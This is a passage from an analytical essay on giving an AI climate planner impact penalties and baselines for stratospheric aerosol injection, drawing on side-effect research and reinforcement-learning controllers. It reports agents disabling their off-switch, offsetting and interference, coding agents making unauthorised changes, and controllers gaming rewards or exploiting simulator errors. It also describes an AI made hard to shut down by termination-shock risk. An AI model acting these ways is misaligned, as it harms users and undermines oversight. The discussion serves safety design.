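The exact method avoided every side effect but ran out of memory on a level with three boxes. The estimate could handle that level and prevented about two-thirds of the damage.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals, although five goals were enough in the box puzzle. The version that planned ahead got the best result in every gridworld. A variant that counted only losses disabled its off-switch, as expected from the argument for counting gains.

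*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents SafeLife, a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby are worth nothing, so an agent that maximises only points will often wreck them. The benchmark scores side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

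*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single auxiliary goal was enough to help avoid side effects. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, although the number had no obvious meaning.

AUP caused 28%, 39%, 63% and roughly 75% as many side effects on the four tasks as an agent that learned from points alone. It earned more points than that agent on the task where new cells appeared at random, and fewer on one of the others. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting grid also prevented damage on the three static tasks. Where cells appeared at random, agents trained with this penalty usually earned no points, because the grid kept changing by itself. The climate also changes by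 itself, so this result favours AUP over the cruder penalty for planetary interventions. But the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, and a planetary intervention would be new.

### Side effects of language-model agents

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have since turned to agents built on language models, mostly testing them or blocking their riskier actions. The tests show that the problem has persisted as agents have become more capable.

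*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless requests. In one, a user wanted a script that would append one file's contents to another without duplicating them if run again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Harm is probably much rarer in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm.

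*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks with built-in traps, such as two messages with the same subject. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Without the ambiguous requests, the rate among runs that achieved the goal falls to 4.1%.

This test defines a side effect as any change outside an explicit list of permitted ones. An AI that adjusts a running SAI programme could have a list that permits it to change the release rate at named sites and nothing else. But the list would cover only the AI's actions, and a permitted release can still shift tropical rainfall.

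AI reviewers are not yet a dependable safeguard either. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested models as judges of other agents' computer work. GPT-5.5, the best at recognising side effects, correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. It may have noticed some of the other side effects but labelled them as a different kind of mistake.

Some newer safeguards use the older ideas. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action by whether the agent could undo it. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one the agent can only compensate for scores less, and one with effects outside the system scores zero. Every release of particles into the stratosphere would presumably score zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents by replacing its learned values with scores from several overseers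 and adjusting the weight as failures occur.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) called a formal definition of low impact elusive, and that still seems right. Nobody appears to have run any of these measures in a climate model.

### When the task itself is a large impact

Cooling the planet by half a degree would change many of the variables that Armstrong and Levinstein propose for measuring an AI's impact. An AI with a strong enough low-impact penalty would therefore not do it, no matter how gently it could be done.

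Armstrong and Levinstein consider a similar case, in which people want to use AI to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and counts its own answer as low-impact. This method would work badly for SAI. If one AI chose the tonnage and another the latitudes, neither would have a reason to prevent the effect on tropical rain, because that effect depends on both choices.

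It seems better to set the amount of cooling as a constraint and use the impact measure only to choose among plans that meet it. Changes that all these plans share, such as thicker sea ice, then do not affect the ranking. A plan that also thins the ozone layer would still rank below one that does not.

Impact measures in general also have trouble with chaos. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many real environments are chaotic. A single flight can change the weather weeks later, so a measure that compares two individual futures will find a large impact in almost everything. The penalty then either stops the agent from doing anything or is so weak that the agent may cause a hurricane. Comparing the probabilities of different outcomes would avoid this problem. Climate researchers already do something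 similar when they run a model ten times with SAI and ten times without, and SafeLife averages over 1,000 successive states to score its agents.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. A penalty on tonnes of stratospheric particles would have the same fault, because it would favour whatever material cooled most per tonne, even if that material destroyed ozone.

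Auxiliary goals can help, because designers can choose goals that people value. Lindner and colleagues object that specifying what people value is the original problem again. That is true, but this version of the problem may be easier. For example, the goal "people can still restore the ozone layer" covers damage from chlorine, nitrogen oxides or a reaction that nobody has discovered, as long as the model can simulate the damage.

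An impact measure can also discourage good side effects. If an AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide while doing another job, the penalty might stop the AI from using it. Counting only losses would fix this but would also remove AUP's protection against an agent that gains power. A specification could instead count only losses for the environment but every change in the AI's own abilities. People would then have to own and control the aircraft for an SAI programme, because a fleet under the AI's control would greatly increase its abilities.

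The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set safely. In the AUP gridworlds, agents never finished a task that ended at a goal square if $\lambda$ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to acting dangerously. In the worked example, lowering $\lambda$ from 4 to 1 would skip the range where the planner chooses iron. Designers can at least search for the weight in a simulator. They could also set a maximum impact directly, since a penalty with the right weight often gives the same answer as a constraint.

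Detecting delayed harm requires a long simulation. The planning agents in the AUP tests looked nine steps ahead. If each step were a year, such a planner would miss the loss of nutrients from tropical fisheries, which may begin decades after ships add iron to the Southern Ocean.

Computing power is another obstacle. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so the computation grows even faster than in the grid method for viability kernels. With only ten levels for each of the fourteen planetary control variables, there are $10^{28}$ pairs. The states would also have to be broad, such as thirty-year averages, because the weather never repeats exactly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using representative states and giving more weight to those that people care about. AUP needs only one learned value for each goal, but learning that value still means finding a good way to achieve the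 goal, such as restoring the ozone layer.

All these measures depend on the simulator, as constraints do. None of them would detect that Russell's catalyst uses up oxygen unless the simulator included oxygen.

The auxiliary goals for a planetary intervention should describe what people can do, such as growing food in the Sahel or fishing off Peru. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. An AI does not breathe, so it could still pursue many random goals after people had suffocated. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) takes a step toward protecting people's options by examining how a growing group of AI agents can preserve a supervisor's ability to intervene.

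Given these weaknesses, the best use of an impact measure may be to have the AI ask its designers for feedback when the score is high, an option Lindner and colleagues mention near the end of their paper. An AI that designs plans for people to judge could flag every plan with an unusually high score and report which variables caused it. A false alarm would then take some time to check, and nobody would have to find the perfect weight.

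### Planetary control variables as auxiliary goals

The planetary boundaries could supply the auxiliary goals. For example, the boundary of 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide would become the goal of returning to 350 ppm, and a plan would lose points for delaying that return. Nobody appears to have tried this, so we can only infer its merits.

The main advantage is that a goal can be useful even when the matching constraint is impossible to meet. No plan can bring carbon dioxide below 350 ppm this year, but plans differ in how soon they would let people reach that level. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so at least one option always remains. Measurements and models of the variables also exist, and fourteen goals is a manageable number. The many links between the nine processes are encouraging too, because AUP relies on damage to one thing making other goals harder to reach.

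Those links do not cover every harm. Iron fertilisation worsens none of the framework's variables and would probably not delay a return to most of the boundaries either. The designers would have to add goals for ocean oxygen, the deep sea and the stratosphere.

Some of the variables make poor goals because they measure yearly rates. For example, the extinction rate could return to its boundary after the most vulnerable species had all died out. A goal of keeping today's species alive would protect those species better.

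A more serious problem is that most of the variables measure human pressure on the planet. If Russell's catalyst killed most people, farming and industry would shrink, and nitrogen use, water use and forest cover would move back towards their boundaries. A measure that counted only losses could score many of these changes as harmless. Counting every change would register them, but would also penalise real recovery. Adding goals for people would be safer, such as having enough food, water and electricity, and being able to end the intervention.

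Slow goals need a discount factor high enough for delays to affect their scores noticeably. At the removal rate used earlier, 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, returning to 350 ppm takes 119 years, so a discount factor of 0.97 a year reduces that goal's score to 0.027. A plan that added 10 ppm would delay the return by 16 years but lower the score by only 0.01. With a factor of 0.996, the value that worked best in the AUP box puzzle, the score would fall by almost four times as much.

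The score also depends on the technology the planner expects people to have. If they could remove 50 billion tonnes a year, the same 10 ppm would cause a delay of less than two years. A planner that assumes cheap and powerful repair methods will accept almost any damage, so people should decide which technologies the calculation may include.

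## Choosing the comparison case in a warming world

An impact measure scores how much the world differs from a baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters in a room where only the agent moves things. But the climate is already changing, so the same cooling programme can look harmless against one baseline and destructive against another.

### Three baselines and the behaviour they encourage

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in their 2018 work on relative reachability. The starting state baseline is the world as it was when people switched the agent on. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

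Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds built to expose bad incentives. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With the starting state baseline, agents trained on relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. The researchers call this interference. The other two baselines didn't cause interference, because the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

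In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. Many agents collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented this because it penalizes each action only once, when the action earns its reward.

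The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison takes place. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates the futures that follow from acting and from not acting, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compares them.

### The same baselines in a cooling programme

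Nobody appears to have applied these baselines to a climate intervention, so their effects there must be inferred. Suppose an AI starts stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in 2035 to hold warming at 1.5°C.

| Baseline | Comparison world in 2060 | Behaviour it would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world of 2035 | Preventing changes, including ones that people want |
| Inaction | A hotter 2060 with no programme | Undoing the cooling after collecting the reward |
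| Stepwise inaction | 2060 without the latest injection | Treating a sudden stop as harmless |

The starting state baseline rewards the AI for keeping the climate as it was in 2035. If the measure counts every change, the AI has a reason to prevent the ozone layer from recovering and to prevent another country from removing carbon dioxide. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize those improvements, but it would still give the AI a reason to stop people from mining ore or clearing land for a town, just as the gridworld agent had a reason to take away the sushi.

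Under an inaction baseline, the cooling itself counts as a side effect. The world would have kept getting hotter without the programme, so the penalty grows each year the programme succeeds. If the AI earns its reward only once, for reaching the target, it could then improve its score by letting the planet warm again.

Krakovna later proposed a repair in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published under the name Vika, 2020). The designer can reward the agent for every step at which the task remains done. The agent then loses reward if it undoes the task but still gains from undoing unwanted effects, such as by closing a door it left open on the way to the shop. For SAI, a yearly reward for staying at 1.5°C would discourage the AI from undoing the cooling, while the penalty would encourage it to limit the ozone loss. But the reward has to cover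 everything people wanted from the cooling. A reward for average temperature alone would not protect the sea ice that the programme had saved.

The stepwise baseline depends on the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If the AI runs the injections itself, switching it off stops them. The AI therefore incurs a penalty for another year of injections but none for stopping them, however large the programme has become.

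Inaction rollouts do not solve this. They would compare stopping next year with stopping this year, and the planet warms rapidly in both futures. Because the two futures differ so little, the AI incurs almost no penalty for making the world dependent on the programme.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering at any moment, so if side effects are judged against doing nothing, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. In the same way, an AI running a large stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme could kill a coral reef without penalty if suddenly stopping the programme would have killed it anyway.

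### What happens when the cooling stops

Reflective particles offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper, calls the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature without the intervention "ecological debt". If a large programme stopped permanently, the temperature would rise by most of that gap over about a decade, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*.

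*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that a shock requires a large amount of cooling (at least a few tenths of a degree), a sudden end to it, and an interruption of many months or longer. Climate models suggest that about half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years of a sudden change in forcing. If people can tolerate an extra 0.2°C in a decade, they can therefore abruptly stop a programme that provides 0.4°C of cooling.

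The interruption has to be long because the particles take time to fall. About 92% would remain after a month, and losing half would take more than eight months. In *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024), Farley and colleagues simulated one-year gaps, two-year gaps and a permanent stop. SRM360 reports that a one-year gap reduced the cooling by about 20%, and that the lost cooling soon returned. Marine cloud brightening allows less time, though the planet would still take weeks to warm substantially.

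*Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites a calculation by Matthews and Caldeira that warming after a permanent stop could be up to 20 times as fast as today. Ecologists have estimated how fast species would then have to move to stay at the same temperature, using simulations from four climate models in which a programme of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year stopped after five decades. The typical speed on land was about 10 km a year, nearly three times the speed under moderate emissions without SAI. Animals have recently shifted their ranges by an average of 1.7 km a year.

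Volcanoes offer some direct evidence. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* finds that Arctic warming rebounded quickly once the particles from eruptions such as Pinatubo had cleared. This supports the mechanism but is of little use for estimating the size of a shock, because an eruption masks only a year or two of warming, while an SAI programme could mask many decades.

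The likelihood of a shock is a separate question. Parker and Irvine complain that most simulations combine very high emissions with an instant and permanent stop. They expect countries to keep spare aircraft and take over from one another, because the cost would be low compared with the harm from a shock. By their estimate, the world economy would have to shrink by over 90% before a programme cost the top 20 economies more than 1% of their remaining income.

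That argument is persuasive about money but less so about politics, because several countries would have to stay willing and able to step in for decades. Parker and Irvine also concede that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. Putting one AI in charge of every aircraft would create a similar weakness, because spreading the planes across many airfields would not help if the software failed.

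### The shock in a one-box model

A very simple climate model shows where the speed comes from. It treats the Earth's surface as a single box that warms while it gains more energy than it loses:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \alpha T.$$

$T$ is the extra warming since the intervention stopped, and $F$ is the forcing the intervention had been cancelling. The heat capacity $C$ is the energy needed to warm the box by one kelvin. The feedback $\alpha$ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each kelvin of warming.

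This example uses illustrative values of 8 W yr m⁻² K⁻¹ for $C$ and 1.2 W m⁻² K⁻¹ for $\alpha$. The programme had been cancelling 3 watts per square metre, almost as much as today's entire human-caused forcing, and all of that cooling disappears at once. The planet then warms at an initial rate of

$$\frac{F}{C} = \frac{3}{8} \approx 0.4 \text{ K a year},$$

which is about 14 times the present rate. As the box warms, it loses more energy to space, and the warming levels off at

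$$\frac{F}{\alpha} = \frac{3}{1.2} = 2.5 \text{ K}.$$

At time $t$ in years, the warming is $2.5\,(1 - e^{-t/6.7})$, or 0.35 K after one year and 1.9 K after ten.

The model leaves out the slow fall of the particles. If their cooling effect shrinks by a factor of e each year, the planet warms by only 0.13 K in the first year, and the warming rate peaks in the third year at about 0.27 K per year.

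It also has no deep ocean. The ocean's surface warms quickly while its depths take centuries, so a single box gets the timing wrong. Parker and Irvine cite climate models in which about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. The box gives 14%, 78% and almost 100% over the same periods, so it warms too slowly at first and too quickly later.

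Several other omitted factors would make matters worse. Greenhouse gas emissions might continue, and the warming could release carbon stored on land and in the sea. Land would also warm faster than the ocean, which would disrupt regional rainfall.

### What should count as doing nothing

Once a large intervention is running, doing nothing is no longer safe, so somebody has to decide which action the AI treats as its no-op. The table compares stopping, continuing and two planned phase-downs, using the same one-box model with greenhouse gases held constant.

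| No-op | Warming after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.35 K | 1.9 K | 2.5 K |
| Continue at the same strength | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase down over 10 years | 0.02 K | 1.2 K | 2.5 K |
| Phase down over 125 years | Under 0.01 K | 0.1 K | 0.9 K |

Stopping works as the no-op for a programme that provides less than about 0.4°C of cooling, because an AI that stops when in doubt should not cause a termination shock. This is a good reason to keep early programmes that small.

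Using continued injection as the no-op avoids the termination shock however large the programme is, but it counts ending the programme as an impact. The AI would then have a reason to keep injecting forever, even after carbon removal had made the particles unnecessary. Parker and Irvine worry that people harmed by SAI, especially poor people, might be unable to end it, and this no-op would make those people's position worse.

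"Continue" is also ambiguous, since it could mean releasing the same tonnage of particles every year or holding the same temperature. If emissions continue, holding the temperature takes more particles each year, so the AI would be expanding the programme even though its behaviour was classed as doing nothing.

A planned phase-down seems the best choice for a large programme, provided it is slow enough. Parker and Irvine suggest taking 50 years for each degree of cooling, which gives the 125 years in the table, to keep the extra warming to 0.2°C a decade. Waxman and colleagues' shutdown requirement allows the shutdown to take years to a decade, but in the one-box model a ten-year phase-down of this programme warms the planet by 1.2 K within the decade. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) uses a five-year phase-out to represent a rapid stop.

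One objection is that a phase-down stretches the meaning of "baseline". In the discussion under her 2020 post, Vika said that a baseline should describe "what happens by default", not what ought to happen. The baseline is meant to avoid blaming the agent for things the agent did not cause. A schedule of 50 years for each degree is a judgement about how much warming people will accept.

But people design the default for an SAI programme. If they keep spare aircraft and a written phase-down schedule, the programme will phase down slowly when the AI stops acting. Turner similarly proposed, in the same discussion, training a simpler policy to stand in for inaction. A written schedule would be easier to inspect than a trained policy.

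The schedule therefore has to work without the AI. Human crews or a separate, simple controller should be able to take over in the months before the particles' cooling effect fades, so that people could switch off the AI without stopping the cooling. If nobody else could fly the aircraft, shutting down a misbehaving AI would risk a termination shock, and that risk would protect the AI from shutdown almost as well as disabling its off-switch would.

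Even a sensible no-op only helps to judge the next step. Each year's injections may differ little from the first year of a phase-down, while the ecological debt grows for decades. This is another reason to limit masked forcing, as suggested earlier. The specification should also lengthen the phase-down as the debt grows, because a schedule written for half a degree of cooling would be far too short for two degrees.

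### Reference periods in climate research

Climate researchers face the same choice when they judge a simulation of SAI. They can compare it with a future that has the same greenhouse gases but no SAI, which is close to the inaction baseline. They can also use the present day, which resembles the starting state baseline, or an earlier period with the same average temperature.

The choice of comparison case can determine whether an intervention breaches a rainfall limit. Modellers used the climate model CESM2 to simulate a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme that held warming at 1.5°C. In this model, each degree of warming adds about 2% to global rainfall. The programme prevented 0.9°C of warming, so global rainfall in the 2050s and 2060s was roughly 2% lower than it would have been without SAI. Compared with 2020–2039, though, global rainfall did not change significantly. A constraint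 that allowed a 1% loss would rule out the programme under the first comparison but permit it under the second.

The choice of comparison case can reverse a conclusion. The same modellers examined the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and is weakening as the planet warms. Relative to 2020–2039, the circulation weakened less under programmes with stronger cooling. But when they compared each programme with the past period that had the same global temperature, stronger cooling went with more weakening. The same simulations gave opposite results because the circulation had been stronger in the cooler past periods.

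No single comparison period is right for every purpose, because the harm from a change depends partly on what people and ecosystems have already adapted to. One option is to compare a programme's effects with a range of past conditions, for example by requiring regional rainfall to stay within the range of several past decades. As with choosing an edition of the planetary boundaries, people should choose the comparison themselves, before the planner runs.

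Matching a past temperature does not restore the past climate. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) compares simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection starting in 2035 and in 2045, both with a temperature target of about 1.4°C. The later start needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide a year, even after the surface temperatures had converged, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay. In both cases the deep ocean was still gaining heat while the surface temperature stayed constant.

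Most differences at the surface were small by the 2060s, and Arctic sea ice recovered equally well from either start. But during the delay, thawing permafrost released at least 450 million tonnes of carbon, which refreezing the soil did not bring back. Any part of the Antarctic ice sheet that melted in that time would also stay lost. The one clear benefit of the delay was to Antarctic ozone, whose lowest level during the programme matched that of about 2035 instead of 2025. These results come from one model and a ten-year delay. Brody and colleagues note that SAI failed to restore the Atlantic circulation in another study, where the delay was several decades.

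These results show a bias in all the baselines that treat inaction as neutral. If an AI waits from 2035 to 2045, an impact penalty does not count the lost carbon or the larger programme it will need later. This is fair for assigning blame, since the AI did not cause the warming, but it is a poor guide to when to start. A planner that advises people on timing should report the harms and benefits of each year of waiting.

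## Trying out limits in climate models and checking them in the real world

Limits, penalties and a baseline can seem sensible and still lead a system to outcomes nobody wanted. For SAI, climate models are the safest place to find that out, and researchers already let algorithms choose the doses in simulated programmes. In a real programme, people must also be able to tell whether it is keeping to its limits, which they could not do for some of the limits proposed so far.

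### How algorithms steer simulated SAI

Most of these simulations use a feedback controller, which works much like a thermostat. In a simplified version with one target, the dose in year $n$ is

$$u_n = p_n + k_P\,e_n + k_I\sum_{j\le n} e_j.$$

Here $p_n$ is the dose that researchers expected to need, and the error $e_n$ is how far the planet is above its target temperature. The constants $k_P$ and $k_I$ set how strongly the controller responds to this year's error and to the sum of all errors so far. If the particles cool less than expected, the errors add up and the dose rises until the temperature reaches the target.

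Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*, extended this to three targets. Their simulation ran from 2020 to 2099 under very high emissions. Every year the controller adjusted the sulphur dioxide released at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N to hold three numbers at their 2020 levels:

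$$T_0 = \langle T\rangle,\qquad T_1 = \langle T\sin\psi\rangle,\qquad T_2 = \left\langle T\,\tfrac{1}{2}(3\sin^2\psi-1)\right\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the Earth's surface, and $\psi$ is latitude. $T_0$ is the global average temperature, $T_1$ rises when the north warms more than the south, and $T_2$ rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. As Lee and colleagues explain, a controller can adjust $T_0$ by changing the total dose, $T_1$ by changing the split between the hemispheres, and $T_2$ by moving the dose towards the equator or the poles. The adjustments interfere with one another. In Kravitz's model, an even layer of particles with an aerosol optical depth (AOD) of 0.1 cools the planet by about 0.5°C but also lowers $T_1$ by 0.12, so the controller has to correct the balance between the hemispheres.

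The controller met all three targets, but the targets still allowed many side effects. They were yearly averages, so the controller could meet them even though summers became too cool and winters stayed too warm. The water cycle also weakened compared with 2020. Changes that cancel out along a line of latitude, such as equal warming and cooling in two regions at 20°N, would not affect any of the three numbers.

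By the last year, the controller had raised the dose to 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly as much as three Pinatubo eruptions. A controller like this keeps raising the dose as long as the planet is too warm, unless someone caps it.

Feedback therefore shifts a model's errors from the temperature to the dose. If real particles cool half as well as the model predicted, the controller would still hold the temperature, but with twice the dose, and side effects that grow with the dose would roughly double. A specification that relies on feedback needs a limit on the dose and a rule for whether the temperature target or the dose limit takes priority when they conflict.

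### A controller that learns

Linear controllers like this one take a lot of tuning by hand, and in 2025 none had yet managed more than three climate objectives at once. Reinforcement learning could in principle handle many more. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) made the first proposal to use it, in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*. Once a year, their agent would choose one of ten doses for each of 73 bands of latitude, which gives $10^{73}$ combinations. Its reward would depend only on the place that had changed most:

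$$r = -\max_i\,(a\,p_i + b\,q_i).$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the sizes of the changes in rainfall and temperature in grid square $i$ since preindustrial times, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. This reward protects the worst-affected place, which an average would not. But the climate model has 7,008 grid squares, and in most years chance alone will give at least one very unusual weather, so the agent would lose many of its points for things it had not caused. The reward would also not penalize harm that occurs after a ten-year episode ends.

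Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) published the first working example in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They suddenly doubled the carbon dioxide in an older, simplified climate model from 390 to 780 parts per million. Without stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the model warmed by 2.67°C over the next 30 years.

Every month, a neural network took in maps of how far the climate had moved from its present state, and set the concentration of particles in seven bands of latitude. The maps covered temperature and rainfall minus evaporation, which is roughly the water left over for rivers and soil. The reward for each month was

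$$r = -\sqrt{\left(\frac{d_T}{D_T}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_W}{D_W}\right)^2},$$

where $d_T$ and $d_W$ are the average sizes of the changes in temperature and in rainfall minus evaporation. $D_T$ and $D_W$ are the same averages with doubled carbon dioxide and no SAI. A month with no change would score 0, and a month as altered as the doubled world would score −1.41. Thirty years of such months would add up to about −509.

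The network began with random doses and a total score of about −400. After 34 training runs of 30 simulated years each, it reached −99. The best strategy that kept the concentration the same everywhere and at all times scored −124, so the network's total penalty was a fifth smaller. The network also did better on temperature and water separately, although earlier work with the same model had found no pattern of particles that did much better on water than an even layer.

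### What the controller did to earn its score

The controller overcooled the tropics and left the poles too warm. The reward probably encouraged this, because it averages errors by area. The regions beyond 60° of latitude cover 13% of the Earth, while those within 30° of the equator cover half, so an error of 1°C across both polar regions lowers the reward only as much as an error of 0.27°C throughout the tropics. The reward also falls only in proportion to the error, so an Arctic that is 4°C too warm lowers it four times as much as one that is 1°C too warm, even if the warmer Arctic loses far more than four times as much ice.

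However, the reward cannot fully explain the pattern, because the even layer of particles left the same one, as do many other simulations of SAI. The two halves of the reward also conflict, since particles near the poles do most to restore temperature and particles over the tropics do most to restore the water balance. A separate limit on polar temperature would stop the controller from making that trade-off based on area.

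The controller also slightly damped the climate's natural variability. Even an undisturbed climate would not score 0, because temperature and rainfall vary around their averages. The controller scored slightly better than Quan and colleagues' estimate for an undisturbed climate, meaning its simulated planet stayed closer to the present-day average than the present-day climate does. The reward penalizes natural swings as if they were harm, so suppressing them earns points, much as the gridworld agent earned points by keeping the sushi from the customer.

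The researchers had expected this problem and scored five-year averages instead of single months, which kept the effect small. The drawback is that if a region suddenly dries out, a five-year average shows only a fifth of the change after the first year.

The third behaviour appeared when SAI started later. In the first version of the task, SAI began when carbon dioxide doubled, and the controller kept the total amount of particles almost constant. In another version, SAI began about five years later, when the planet was already 1.5°C warmer than the target. The controller started with about 50% more particles than were needed in the long run and reduced the amount over ten years.

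The one-box climate model used earlier for termination shock shows why this earned a better score: the model's surface takes years to shed heat. With the same illustrative values, a planet that is 1.5°C too warm and gets just enough cooling to cancel the carbon dioxide's effect accumulates 10 degree-years of excess warmth before it settles. (One degree-year is 1°C of excess for a year.) If operators apply one and a half times the cooling needed to cancel a doubling of carbon dioxide, the excess disappears in about four and a half years and adds up to only 3 degree-years.

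The large early dose scores best because the reward penalises every month of excess warmth but not rapid increases in the dose. Quan and colleagues warn that a real programme could hardly build up so fast and still test its technology on the way. A cap on how quickly the dose may change would rule this strategy out, but it would also mean a few warmer years.

In a third version of the task, the reward counted only temperature within 30° of the equator, as if a group of tropical countries had ordered the programme. The controller again began with a large dose. Changes in rainfall and effects on people living further from the equator could not lower its score.

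These results are more informative about rewards than about the Earth. The model's ocean is a single layer without currents, so it cannot simulate the Atlantic circulation weakening or heat collecting in the deep sea. Its particles affect only radiation and stay wherever the controller puts them, whereas real operators could choose only where to release them. The controller was also trained and tested on the same doubling of carbon dioxide. The researchers did not compare it with a linear controller, so it may have outperformed only a weak baseline.

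A fair test of a full set of constraints would need a model with ozone chemistry, moving particles and a deep ocean. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art model would take about 3,000 simulated years, or two months on 2,000 processors. That is expensive, but a government considering cooling the planet could easily afford it.

### When the simulator is wrong

A learning agent can raise its score in a simulator by exploiting a mistake in the simulator as well as by finding a good plan. In reality, particles clump together as the dose rises, and bigger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne. Quan's model left this out, so nothing in its physics would have stopped the controller from getting unlimited cooling by adding more particles. Because the researchers knew about this omission, they were able to prevent the problem in advance by capping the concentration.

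An emulator, which is a fast statistical imitation of a climate model, adds errors of its own. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold wanted one because their model, HadCM3, took about 15 hours to simulate a year. They planned to tune it on 2,000 samples, with the share of aerosol in each band drawn at random from a distribution that makes extreme patterns rare. Under that distribution, nearly every sample would have between 35% and 65% of its particles in each hemisphere.

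The emulator's training data would therefore contain almost no examples of SAI in a single hemisphere, the pattern most likely to disrupt the monsoons. Its forecasts for such a programme would be little better than guesses, and an agent that searches widely enough will find plans for which those forecasts are wrongly favourable.

One remedy is to keep returning to the full model. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold intended to check every finished strategy in HadCM3 or other climate models. The conference abstract *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections and their Effect on Climate* (Agrawal and Schroder de Witt, 2023) describes alternating between training the agent and updating the emulator, but gives no results. If each update adds new simulations of the strategies the agent currently prefers, it will correct the emulator where the agent is most likely to exploit its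 errors.

Simple relationships are also harder for an AI system to exploit. Hornigold (2023) found in his thesis, *Can geoengineering be optimised?*, that the temperature effects of different aerosol patterns in HadCM3 are roughly additive. If they are, a few simulations can predict the temperature under many other patterns, and anyone can check an emulator's answer by adding the effects together. The finding does not cover rainfall or ozone.

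None of this helps if HadCM3 is wrong, and climate models disagree about things that determine which plan is best. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best release latitudes in an American model, CESM, and a British one, UKESM. The best releases were at high latitudes in the British model and at lower latitudes in the American one, mainly because the two models warm in different patterns as greenhouse gases increase. Henry (2023) similarly found that a model's own feedbacks shape the pattern of cooling more than the position of the particles does. He also found important differences between models in rainfall over tropical land, even without SAI.

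Releases at 15° and 60° in each hemisphere worked reasonably well in both of the models compared. For a planetary intervention, a plan that is fairly good in every model is probably better than one that is excellent in only one.

The models disagree about side effects too. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same layer of particles, enough to hold the global temperature near its present level under moderate emissions. Global average ozone fell in all five during the first three decades, by up to about 10 Dobson units (DU), ten times the 1 DU that Stardust's researchers would allow. The heating of the tropical lower stratosphere differed between models by up to 4 K, more than twice the 1.5 K limit on the same list. The spread would probably be wider if each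 model formed its own particles.

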